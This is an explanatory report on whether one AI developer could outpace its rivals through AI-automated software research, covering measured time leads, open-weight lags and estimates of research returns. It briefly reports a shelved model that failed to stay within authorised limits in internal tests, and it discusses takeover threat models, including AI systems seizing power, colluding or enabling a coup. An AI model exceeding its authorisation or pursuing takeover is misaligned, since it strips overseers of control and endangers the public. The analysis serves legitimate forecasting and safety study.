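# Compute-bound and software-bound AI progress: can the leading developer escape its rivals?

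## What it would mean for one AI developer to escape its rivals

An AI developer would escape its rivals if its systems became so much more capable than everyone else's that nobody could check what they did, or catch up in time to matter. This has become a practical question because AI systems now do a growing share of the research that leads to their successors. If computing power is the main limit on that research, a rival with similar hardware should stay close. If ideas are the main limit, the developer whose AI systems are best at research can use them to build better ones, and its lead might grow fast. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on the computing limit mixed in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a joint paper by academics and staff of several AI companies.

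### How AI systems improve

A modern AI system is built around a model, which is a very large set of numbers that training adjusts, often over months, until the model does its tasks well. A developer can get a better model by using more or better hardware, or by improving the software. Software here means everything other than hardware that makes AI better: algorithms, training methods, data, code and the tools around a model. For example, a training method that needs less computation and a better set of practice problems are both software advances.

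The usual measure of software is algorithmic efficiency (A), which rises as a developer needs less computing power ("compute") to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same level with half the compute, A doubles.

AI developers use compute to train new models, to test research ideas in experiments, and to run finished models for customers or internally, which is called inference. These uses compete for the same chips. The competition increases once AI systems do the research, because running the AI researchers takes chips that their own experiments need.

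The loop in which AI does AI research has two steps, as Chan and colleagues describe it. Better AI systems enlarge the research workforce, since a company can run many copies at once, and the larger workforce then produces still better systems. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, the compute of a single leading developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands of human ones. A formula that Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes over from earlier models shows how software feeds the workforce: AI labour equals compute multiplied by efficiency. Double the efficiency and the same chips carry twice the workforce. (Efficiency in this formula means efficiency in running models, which need not rise in step with efficiency in training them.)

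In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI improves AI software, without additional hardware. AI could also speed up hardware progress, but more slowly. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that the main delay in this software feedback loop is the time it takes to train a new leading model, about three months, and that improving an existing model takes much less time. Producing a large stock of chips from a better design takes many months, and building new chip factories takes years. The software loop can also run inside one company, whereas chips come through suppliers in several countries, so Davidson and colleagues expect power to concentrate most in an explosion that runs on software alone.

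Chan and colleagues name four things that could slow the loop down: easy discoveries run out, experiments need compute (and training needs data), some tasks are hard to automate, and long training runs take time no matter who designs them. In a race, what matters is whether these obstacles slow the leader more than the follower. Running out of easy discoveries probably does, since the leader has to search for new ones, while a follower who hears what worked can skip the search.

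### Compute-bound and software-bound research

Research is compute-bound when the compute available for experiments limits its speed, so more or better researchers add little. It is software-bound when ideas and research labour limit its speed, so AI researchers can speed it up without more hardware.

Suppose two developers each have enough chips to run a hundred experiments a month, and one starts using AI researchers that come up with ten times as many worthwhile experiments as its staff did. If both developers were already running a hundred experiments, the research is compute-bound. The developer with the AI researchers can choose its experiments more carefully, but it still runs only a hundred. Its rival also runs a hundred and will not fall far behind. Suppose instead that both had only enough good ideas for ten experiments. The first developer goes from ten experiments to a hundred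 while its rival stays at ten, and it uses what it learns to build the next generation of AI researchers.

The example also shows that what limits a developer's progress can change. Once the first developer fills all hundred slots, it is compute-bound too, and another tenfold increase in ideas helps it much less. Observations from laboratories with a few thousand human researchers may therefore be a poor guide to a laboratory with millions of AI researchers, where chips are scarce relative to labour.

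Whether research is compute-bound or software-bound, the leader's advantage also depends on how much hardware each developer has and how quickly ideas spread. Compute-bound research keeps developers close only if they have similar amounts of compute, and a leader with five times as many chips could pull away even without a feedback loop. The time an idea takes to reach rivals is called the diffusion delay. If ideas leak within weeks, the follower may stay close behind even when research is software-bound, but if they stay secret for a year, the leader can build on each one many times before its rivals have it.

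### A time lead and a capability gap

The leader is the developer that is ahead, and a follower is a rival that reaches the same level later. The time lead between them is the number of months the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The capability gap is the ratio of the leader's software level to the follower's at one moment.

When software improves at a steady pace, a longer time lead means a larger gap between the leader's software and a rival's. If software doubles every *d* months and the leader is *L* months ahead, the gap is a factor of 2 to the power *L*/*d*. A six-month lead means a twofold gap when software doubles every six months, and a 64-fold gap when it doubles every month.

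The table uses invented numbers to show what happens when the pace changes. The leader's software doubles every six months until month 12, every three months until month 18, and every month until month 24, when it reaches its limit. The follower goes through the same stages six months later.

| Month | Leader's level | Follower's level | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
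| 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 64 |
| 30 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1 |

Up to month 24, the follower is never more than six months behind, but the gap grows from 2 to 64. Ord warns that self-improvement would widen the gap in this way between a leader and a rival a few months behind, and make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. In the last row, the leader has hit a ceiling and the follower has drawn level. A large gap may therefore last only a few months, and its importance depends on what the leader can do in that time.

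Real developers would not repeat each other's path exactly. The time lead might grow if the leader used its early success to get more chips, or shrink if a follower copied the leader's work.

Time leads are the easier of the two to measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). These scores show how long a follower took to match the leader's earlier score. But a difference in ECI points is not a ratio of software levels, and a model's score reflects both its compute and its software.

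### The balance-of-power argument

Much of the interest in runaway leaders comes from an argument that many competing AI systems would keep one another in check:

1. By the time any AI system is strong enough to take over the world against human opposition alone, several systems of similar strength exist, with different owners or different aims.
2. A system that tried to take over would threaten the others and their owners, so they would resist.
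3. Against opponents of similar strength the attempt would fail, and a system that foresaw this would not try.

Chan and colleagues argue that institutional checks within and between states and companies hold only while no actor can vastly outthink and outperform the rest. A runaway leader would break that condition. They add that a state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace, and that rivals who feared this might strike first. Davidson and colleagues think a large enough software explosion could concentrate power in one country or even one company, whose leaders might then use AI to stage a coup.

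There is no agreed threshold for how large the gap would have to be, but Ord's formula can illustrate the sizes involved. Suppose the leader has a fifth of the world's AI compute and its rivals have the rest. With a gap of 4, the leader commands as much AI labour as all its rivals together. With a gap of 64, it commands sixteen times as much. This calculation is crude because it treats labour as power and ignores the difference between more workers and cleverer ones. It also assumes that the rivals pool their efforts, which makes the contest look more even than it would be if they worked separately. Still, gaps of 2 and 64 are plainly different situations, and a six-month lead is compatible with either.

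The argument could also fail if systems of equal strength colluded, or if attack were so much easier than defence that equality protected nobody. So evidence that the leading developers will stay close would support the first premise but not the other two.

### Where the dispute comes from

The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. In the passage that Davidson and colleagues and Ord both quote, he defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. He argues that because designing machines is such an activity, this machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would be left far behind. Good compares machines with people in this passage and does not consider a second developer a few months behind the first.

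The second builder became the subject of a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky expected progress to be local, with one system improving itself until it outran everything else. He argued that earlier inventions had made people more productive without changing the brains that did the inventing, whereas a machine that rewrote itself would change the inventor too. He also thought its improvements would not spread to other projects, because AI projects of the time had designs so different that one could hardly use what another had learned.

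Hanson expected progress to be spread across an economy of developers trading improvements. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools, and demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. The team seemed as well placed as any small group to pull ahead of everyone else, but it lost most of its funding within a few years. Hanson argued that it failed to pull ahead because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which accumulate in a large community. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's mouse was nothing like a self-improving AI.

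Hanson and Yudkowsky came closest to agreeing over Hanson's list of factors that affect whether the best competitor can pull ahead. Unequal resources, early wins that make later ones easier, and designs whose quality depends on a few crucial choices all help the leader, while leaks of information and shared standards help its rivals keep up. Yudkowsky accepted these factors and added the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. Most of the current disagreement is still about how much each factor matters. On shared standards, later developments have favoured Hanson's view, because the leading language models are now neural networks of one broad family, and a method that works for one developer has a fair chance of working for another. But Yudkowsky also argued that even if AI systems traded their improvements freely, biological humans could not install them, so a balance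 of power among the machines might still leave people behind.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the local outcome the name it still has, a "decisive strategic advantage". In the passage that Hanson quotes in a reply on his blog Overcoming Bias, a single project goes through the explosion alone and at some point obtains this advantage. The argument depends on timing, because the first project finishes before the second begins only if the explosion is shorter than its lead. Hanson reads Bostrom as expecting delays between projects like the years or decades that separated different countries' nuclear weapons, while Bostrom thought the explosion itself more likely to take minutes to years than decades. Davidson and colleagues now consider an explosion over minutes, hours or days very unlikely, because compute is limited and training a new model takes months. A slower explosion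 gives followers more time to begin their own. If the leader's lasts a year, a follower three months behind is in the middle of its own before the leader's has ended.

Hanson objected on Overcoming Bias that a project with a tiny share of the world's resources would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world together, and he could not see how. He added that most software advances seem to wait for cheaper hardware, an early form of the compute-bound view. The leading projects are no longer tiny. According to Chan and colleagues, leading AI companies now deploy more capital, relative to the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. A leader today would mainly have to outrun a few other companies, but those companies are also very well funded, which is a reason to expect a closer race than the one Bostrom had in mind.

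Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sided with Hanson. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues for a continuous acceleration across many groups rather than a breakthrough within a small one. He argues that before anybody builds a transformative AI, somebody will build a slightly worse version that already changes the world. The Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports his criterion for a slow takeoff, which is that world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. He still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. A slow takeoff in this sense makes escape harder, since the leader would be surrounded by systems nearly as strong as its own. Escape would still be possible, because the criterion concerns world output, which could grow smoothly for four years while one developer's software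 moved far ahead of the next developer's.

### The judgements to make

Whoever wants to know whether a leader could escape has to make these judgements, roughly in this order:

1. How large is the present lead, in months and as a ratio?
2. How much further does software get for each doubling of research effort, and is that enough for progress to accelerate once AI does all the research?
3. How much does AI already speed up AI research?
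4. How far does the supply of compute for experiments hold the research back?
5. Is there hardware waiting for new ideas, or are there ideas waiting for new hardware?
6. How far can software improve before it reaches a ceiling, and how quickly could it get there?
7. How long do ideas take to reach rivals?
8. How much compute does each developer hold?
9. Do AI-designed chips and shared chip factories help the leader or everyone?
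10. Given all these answers, does the capability gap widen or close, and for how long?

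## Measure the current lead

Nobody can observe a time lead until the follower has caught up, so researchers measure a past lag. They take a recent model from the follower, find an earlier model from the leader with about the same score, and count the months between the two releases. The result depends on whose models they compare, which tests they use, and how close two scores must be to count as equal.

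### How long records last

Many of the figures below come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI builds the index by fitting an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, which gives the expected score for a model at any ECI level. Easy benchmarks distinguish between weaker models and hard benchmarks distinguish between stronger ones, so the index can compare models from 2023 and 2026 even though no single test suits both.

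OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, held the top spot on the index the longest, for about a year. OpenAI's o1 was second, at a little over three months, Epoch AI reported in July 2026. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, a news report on Epoch's count.

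The seven-week figure is for individual models, though, and a model's replacement at the top often came from the same company. On Epoch AI's scores of 1 September 2026, the top position passed from one developer to another only nine times in that period. OpenAI held it for three stretches of about six to seven months each. Google DeepMind interrupted them twice, for 16 and 23 days. Training a leading model takes months, so OpenAI almost certainly had its next model close to ready when Google's came out, and Google's lead was mostly due to release dates.

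The time another developer took to match a record is a more direct measure of a lead in time. OpenAI set ten records between September 2024 and April 2026, and on the same scores, rivals took a median of about three and a half months to match them. The times ranged from six weeks to seven months. The seven-month figure, for o3, is doubtful because Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, came within 0.2 points of o3 in under three months.

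OpenAI and Anthropic are closer still. On the September scores, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) leads OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) by 162.5 to 161.7. In the table that Epoch published with its July article, GPT-5.5 Pro leads by 161.3 to 161.0. The gap is too small to identify a leader, since the order changes when Epoch updates its data. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), a commentator's survey of the industry from the second quarter, also described the race between the two as too close to call.

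The other developers trail by more. For the best model each had on 1 September 2026, the table gives the number of months since any developer first released a model with at least the same score.

| Developer | Best model | ECI | Points below Claude Fable 5 | Months behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind (US) | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 | 5 |
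| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 | 5 |
| xAI (US) | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 | 6 |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6 |
| Meta (US) | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6 |

The scores are too uncertain to rank this group reliably. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3 alone runs from 154.7 to 159.7, more than four months of progress at the recent pace. But the group is clearly behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and its American companies are no closer to them than its Chinese ones. So if "several systems of similar strength" means systems within two months of each other, only two developers may have them in late 2026.

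The Chinese lag has been larger over a longer period. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months. Second Thoughts puts the lag at about eight months, arguing that Chinese models do better on benchmarks than in real use.

### Open-weight and closed models

The leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic are closed, meaning that customers can use them over the internet but the companies keep the weights (the numbers inside the models) private. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anybody can download and run it. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so estimates of the open-weight lag and the Chinese lag are partly based on the same models.

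Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the frontier (the best models of any kind) by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, slightly more than the three months it had found for January 2023 to October 2025. For each day, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest ECI so far and measured the time since the latest date when the frontier model was not significantly better. It redrew the benchmark scores at random many times and recomputed the ECI each time. It counted the frontier model as significantly better if the open-weight model came out ahead in fewer than 5% of the redraws.

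The 5% rule favors the follower, which counts as having caught up even if it scores lower in 19 out of 20 redraws. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months.

Epoch also measured the distance in points and found an average of 8. In its September analysis, Epoch estimated that the frontier had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and in an earlier one, about 15 points a year since April 2024. At those rates, the open-weight models were 12 × 8/14 = 6.9 months or 12 × 8/15 = 6.4 months behind. Both figures are closer to the stricter rule's result than to the headline figure of four months. Epoch's 90% interval for the distance, 7 to 11 points, gives a range of 5.6 to 9.4 months across the two rates. Before April 2024, when the frontier gained only about 8 points a year, the same 8-point distance would have meant a lag of about a year.

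The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the company Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on computer hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best models of February, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as a model released five months before it. The upper figure comes from simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One of these attacks takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which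 was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking, so its lag on the long attacks is more than seven months. AISI gives these attacks less weight because it has few of them. But running a research project is more like these attacks, which a model must plan and carry out alone, than like the short tasks, so the larger lag may be the better guide here.

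The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, also tested GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model matched the four-month-old Claude Opus 4.6 on hacking and the six-month-old GPT-5.2 across all subjects combined.

The latest result found is from 16 October 2026. On a version of the ECI for hacking, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In September, Epoch had found a lag of about seven months on a test in which models reason about photographs of furniture assembly. AISI had warned that its own result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. The October result does not indicate that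 the lag has kept shrinking, but the tests differ too much to establish a trend.

### Where the scores mislead

Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models get nearly everything right and the test can no longer separate them. CAISI's results show how a saturated test can hide a gap between models. On PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a set of school competition problems in mathematics, they scored 98.6% and 100%.

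PortBench is also private, unlike the mathematics test, so developers cannot tune their models to it. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software repairs, the same two models were only six points apart, at 75% and 81%. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Epoch likewise says that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and warns that its estimate of four months may therefore be too low.

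Scores also depend on the test harness, the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and budget of text. In the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplied, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified also tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in the harness. A few percentage points can change which older model counts as the match. A new leading model appears about every seven weeks, so moving the match by one model changes the lag by one or two months.

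Even if the scores were perfect, the time a follower took to match an older model would show only its past pace. The programmer yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months on another combined index, from the firm Artificial Analysis. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on this index, and the best closed model had already scored 60. Z.ai took 3.4 months to catch up with GPT-5.4, and it may take longer to reach 60. If the leader is speeding up and the follower is not, every published lag underestimates the current lead.

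### Models that outsiders cannot test

Public scores leave out models that a developer has built but not released. Second Thoughts points out that in the spring of 2026, only Anthropic's engineers and outsiders given access for cybersecurity work could use its best model, Mythos. CAISI tested the preview version, which scored 80% on PortBench. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic put on general sale at the end of May, scored 61%. Anthropic had reached the higher level by April, so for some weeks its customers and most of its rivals were judging it by a clearly weaker model.

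Secrecy lengthens the lead only if the leader holds its models back for longer than the follower does. Suppose the follower releases a comparable model four months after the leader. If both developers hold a new model back for three months, the lag between their internal models is also four months. If the leader waits three months and the follower one, the internal lag is six months. A Chinese company that publishes its weights as soon as they are ready would therefore look closer to OpenAI than it is if OpenAI delays its own releases. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) adds that leading companies could restrict their strongest models to selected customers, which would also make it harder for rivals to learn from them.

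This is a real possibility now that companies delay models for safety. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages from 3 September 2026, starting with a limited set of organisations, according to its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*. Later that month Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, said that the company had shelved the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Nobody outside the company can place that model on the ECI, so the figures above leave out any lead it gives OpenAI. A shelved model can still help with research inside the company, unless the company restricts internal use too. Pausing the training of new models, by contrast, slows the leader and gives followers a chance to catch up.

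Astra's release also shows how much a gap can change in a day. Kimi K3 was about 5 points below the record at the end of August. Epoch's September page on Astra gives the model 167 points, which puts Kimi K3 almost 10 points behind it, or about eight months at 14 points a year. Astra is 4.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5, or nearly four months, but this comparison leaves out the models Anthropic released in September.

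### Low, central and high estimates

| Estimate | Time lead | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 months | Anthropic passed GPT-5.5 Pro after about seven weeks, and the order of the two companies depends on the edition of the index |
| Central | 4 months | Rivals took a median of three and a half months to match OpenAI's records, with a little added for unreleased models |
| High | 9 months | Developers outside the top two trail by up to about seven months on the stricter measures, with two months added for a leader that withholds its best models for longer |

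The low and central estimates describe the lead over the nearest rival. The high estimate would apply if OpenAI or Anthropic dropped out of the race, or if developers other than these two had to maintain the balance of power. The two months added in the high estimate are a guess, because no outsider has measured how much longer the leader holds its models back than its rivals do.

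## Estimate the returns to software research

If software doubles every four and a half months, a developer with a four-month lead has software less than twice as good as its nearest rival's. The gap becomes large only if the doublings become much faster. Whether they will, once AI does all the research, depends on how much each doubling of research effort improves software. Most estimates of this start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth.

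### The research equation

Call the level of software A and the research effort E, which is roughly the number of researchers at work. The speed at which software improves, dA/dt, is then:

dA/dt = E^λ · A^(1−β)

When more researchers work on a problem, some of them will have the same idea, or have to wait for a colleague's result before they can go on. Ord calls this the stepping-on-toes effect, and the exponent λ (lambda) describes how strong it is. If λ is 1, there is no such effect, and twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a month. If λ is 0.5, they make only 1.4 times as much.

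The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder ideas become to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate, or progress as a proportion of the level already reached:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage rate at which a team of constant size improves software. AI researchers have already made some of the easy improvements, such as removing duplicated text from training data, and can't make them again.

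Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. By Ord's formula for AI labour, E is then proportional to A. Writing E = kA, where k is a constant, gives:

growth rate of A = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises with A, so each doubling of software takes less time than the one before. If λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer. The condition for acceleration is usually written as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

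The same ratio can be estimated from history. Suppose that research effort and software both grow at steady rates. For E^λ / A^β to stay constant, β times the growth rate of A must equal λ times the growth rate of E. So r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort, or the number of doublings of software per doubling of effort. (When effort grows steadily, cumulative effort eventually grows at the same rate, so it does not matter here which of them one counts.)

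For example, suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling after full automation takes six months. If r is 2, the next three doublings take 4.2, 3.0 and 2.1 months, and the software gap between the leader and a follower four months behind on the same path widens. If r is 0.5, they take 12, 24 and 48 months, and the gap shrinks even if the follower stays four months behind, because the leader makes less and less progress in four months.

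### Estimates from past research

The best-known evidence from outside AI is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). It found that across a range of industries, products and firms, research effort was rising substantially while the progress each researcher made was falling sharply. The chip industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the density of computer chips at the usual pace.

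Falling productivity per researcher means that β is above zero, but it does not rule out a self-improvement loop, because r can still be well above 1. An 18-fold increase in researchers is about four doublings. If chip density doubled every two years or so for 45 years, it doubled more than 20 times, which makes r about 5. Chip progress did not explode, because denser chips did not produce a proportional number of new chip researchers. An r of 5 is too high for the present purpose, though. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom and colleagues measured effort by research spending, which includes equipment, and that r is lower if only labour increases.

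Computer chess is closer to AI research. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers have reduced the computation it needs to play at a given strength. Progress was fairly smooth between 2013 and 2024, apart from a jump in 2020 when the developers added a neural network. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports the resulting estimate of r as 0.83. If AI had taken over the development of Stockfish on fixed hardware, progress would probably have slowed.

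For AI itself, Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared the growth of efficiency with the growth of research effort. Efficiency growth varied by field. The compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, while for language translation it halved every four to six months. Eth and Davidson gave most weight to language models, where the estimated halving time was eight months for training and, more roughly, under four months for the cost of running a model. They settled on six months for both. They estimate that r is between 1 and 4.

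In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort in three fields. They took the counts from OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work, and combined them with earlier estimates of how fast software had improved in each field. Using a Bayesian method, they began with a range of plausible values for λ and β and used the data to narrow it.

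| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | about 1.2 | 0.38 to 2.71 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Several fields of AI | none given | 1 to 4 | Eth and Davidson |

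Ho and Whitfill's ranges are 90% intervals, and the chess range is a 95% interval. All the central estimates for AI are above 1, and the highest is for language models, the field that matters most here. But in two of Ho and Whitfill's three fields, the interval includes values well below 1, and at those values the loop would fizzle out.

### From today's pace to ten times today's pace

Chan and colleagues used these estimates to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

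For the first doubling they assumed 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of how fast software progress reduces the compute needed for training. The next three doublings take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. The growth rate is ten times its starting value after log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues rounded this up to nine and added up the times:

4.5 months × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

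At that point, AI developers would make a year's worth of progress at today's pace in about five weeks.

After those 17 months, software would be about 370 times better than at the start, compared with 14 times better if it had kept doubling every 4.5 months. A follower going through the same acceleration four months later would by then be behind by a factor of about 18, up from less than 2.

The formula cannot be trusted much beyond month 17. It implies infinitely many doublings in the next two months, so software would become infinitely good about 19 months after the start. In reality, r has to fall below 1 as software approaches its physical limits. Even at month 17, software would be doubling every two weeks, while training a new leading model takes months.

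The 17 months may also be too long, because the calculation starts from today's pace. A developer that went from thousands of human researchers to millions of AI researchers would probably speed up before the loop completed its first cycle. If the new workforce immediately tripled the pace, the first doubling would take 1.5 months, and the later times would shrink by the same factor. The pace would then reach ten times its new starting value in under six months.

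### How well can anyone count research effort?

Ho and Whitfill think the data behind their own estimates are flawed. A count of papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses shortcuts between layers called residual connections, an idea inspired largely by work on computer vision. Counting all vision papers as well would not solve the problem, since most of them have nothing to do with language. (Chan and colleagues describe the measure as a count of unique authors, while Ho and Whitfill write of papers. Neither count shows how many people worked on unpublished research inside companies.)

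Leaving people out does not bias r if their number grew as fast as the number of those included. But Ho and Whitfill think the number of academic researchers probably grew more slowly than the number of company staff. If so, an estimate based only on company staff would overstate the growth of effort, and the true r would be higher.

The same problem arises outside AI. Bloom and colleagues wanted to study the falling price of light but gave up because better generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed, and they could not work out whose research to count. Erdil and colleagues warn that researchers often cannot find any measure of effort that explains progress significantly better than assuming effort makes no difference.

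The speed of software progress is uncertain too, and this can change r substantially. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for each field, so they had to assume steady progress. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year between 2022 and 2025, which is 1.2 doublings a year. Dividing software doublings per year by this figure gives an r of 1.2 if efficiency doubles every eight months, 1.6 if every six months, and 2.2 if every 4.5 months. All three doubling times appear in the literature on language models.

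### Growing compute inflates the estimates

AI companies acquired more chips while hiring more researchers. If the chips helped to produce the new ideas, an estimate based on people alone credits the researchers with the chips' contribution. Some new methods also help mainly in large training runs, so they looked valuable only because compute was growing. Chan and colleagues expect both effects to make r look higher than it would be on fixed hardware.

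A second estimate by Ho and Whitfill shows how much this could matter. It uses OpenAI's figures since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Each year, staff numbers grew by 1.2 doublings and spending on compute by 1.9, while the training efficiency of language models grew by about 1.6. If staff are the only input, r is 1.6/1.2, or about 1.3. But Ho and Whitfill guessed that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, and they weighted the two inputs accordingly. Total research input then grew by about 1.7 doublings a year, and r is 0.96.

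So the same data put r on either side of the threshold, depending on whether compute counts as research effort. There is a good case for counting it, since AI researchers test nearly all their ideas by running experiments. And a lower r is only part of the problem for a loop on fixed hardware, which would have to manage without extra compute from then on. How far additional researchers could make up for that is what Whitfill and Wu (2025) try to measure in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

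### A value of λ that theory does not allow

The 17-month calculation uses a λ of 1.40. Taken literally, this means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord and Tadepalli both restrict λ to 1 or less, since extra researchers duplicate some of the work. Estimates from other fields give little support to the possibility that a larger team can specialise in ways that a small one cannot. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates of this exponent from 0.10 to 0.85, mostly based on patents and national innovation data. Erdil and colleagues also cite a review of many such studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research input.

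A more likely explanation is that the number of papers grew together with something else that sped up research. Compute is the obvious candidate.

Lowering λ does not necessarily lower r. We can estimate the ratio of λ to β from a period of steady growth much better than we can estimate either number alone, so a smaller λ should go with a smaller β. But the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between them, which shrinks as both fall. Suppose r stays at 1.39, as in Chan and colleagues' calculation. With λ at 1, β is 0.72, and progress takes 23 months to become ten times as fast. With λ at 0.5, β is 0.36, and it takes 44 months, during which software has to double about 24 times, a 15-million-fold improvement. Software may not be able to improve that much. An r above 1 therefore does not guarantee that an explosion will be fast, or even that it will get very far before software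 reaches its ceiling.

### What the estimates leave out

Most estimates of r cover only the main phase of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Developers then improve the model, for example by teaching it to use tools or giving it better instructions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the gain in training efficiency at about threefold a year and cites an informal estimate by Anthropic of a further threefold gain from these later improvements. The combined gain is ninefold, which is twice as many doublings a year as a threefold gain. If the measure of research effort stayed the same, r would double, and the compute-adjusted estimate would rise from 0.96 to 1.9.

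That is probably too much. Anthropic's estimate is informal, and many of these improvements make a model better by having it do more computation for each answer. The same amount of compute can then run fewer AI researchers, which cancels some of the gain in quality. Still, the omission is large enough to offset the correction for growing compute.

The equation itself also has a problem. Jones designed it for economies in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but after full automation, research effort could grow by several orders of magnitude in a few years. In the equation, an unlimited number of researchers makes unlimited progress at once. Ho and Whitfill expect it to overstate progress because real researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The error would be greatest at the beginning,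 when the workforce jumps, and late in the explosion, when the doublings come fastest.

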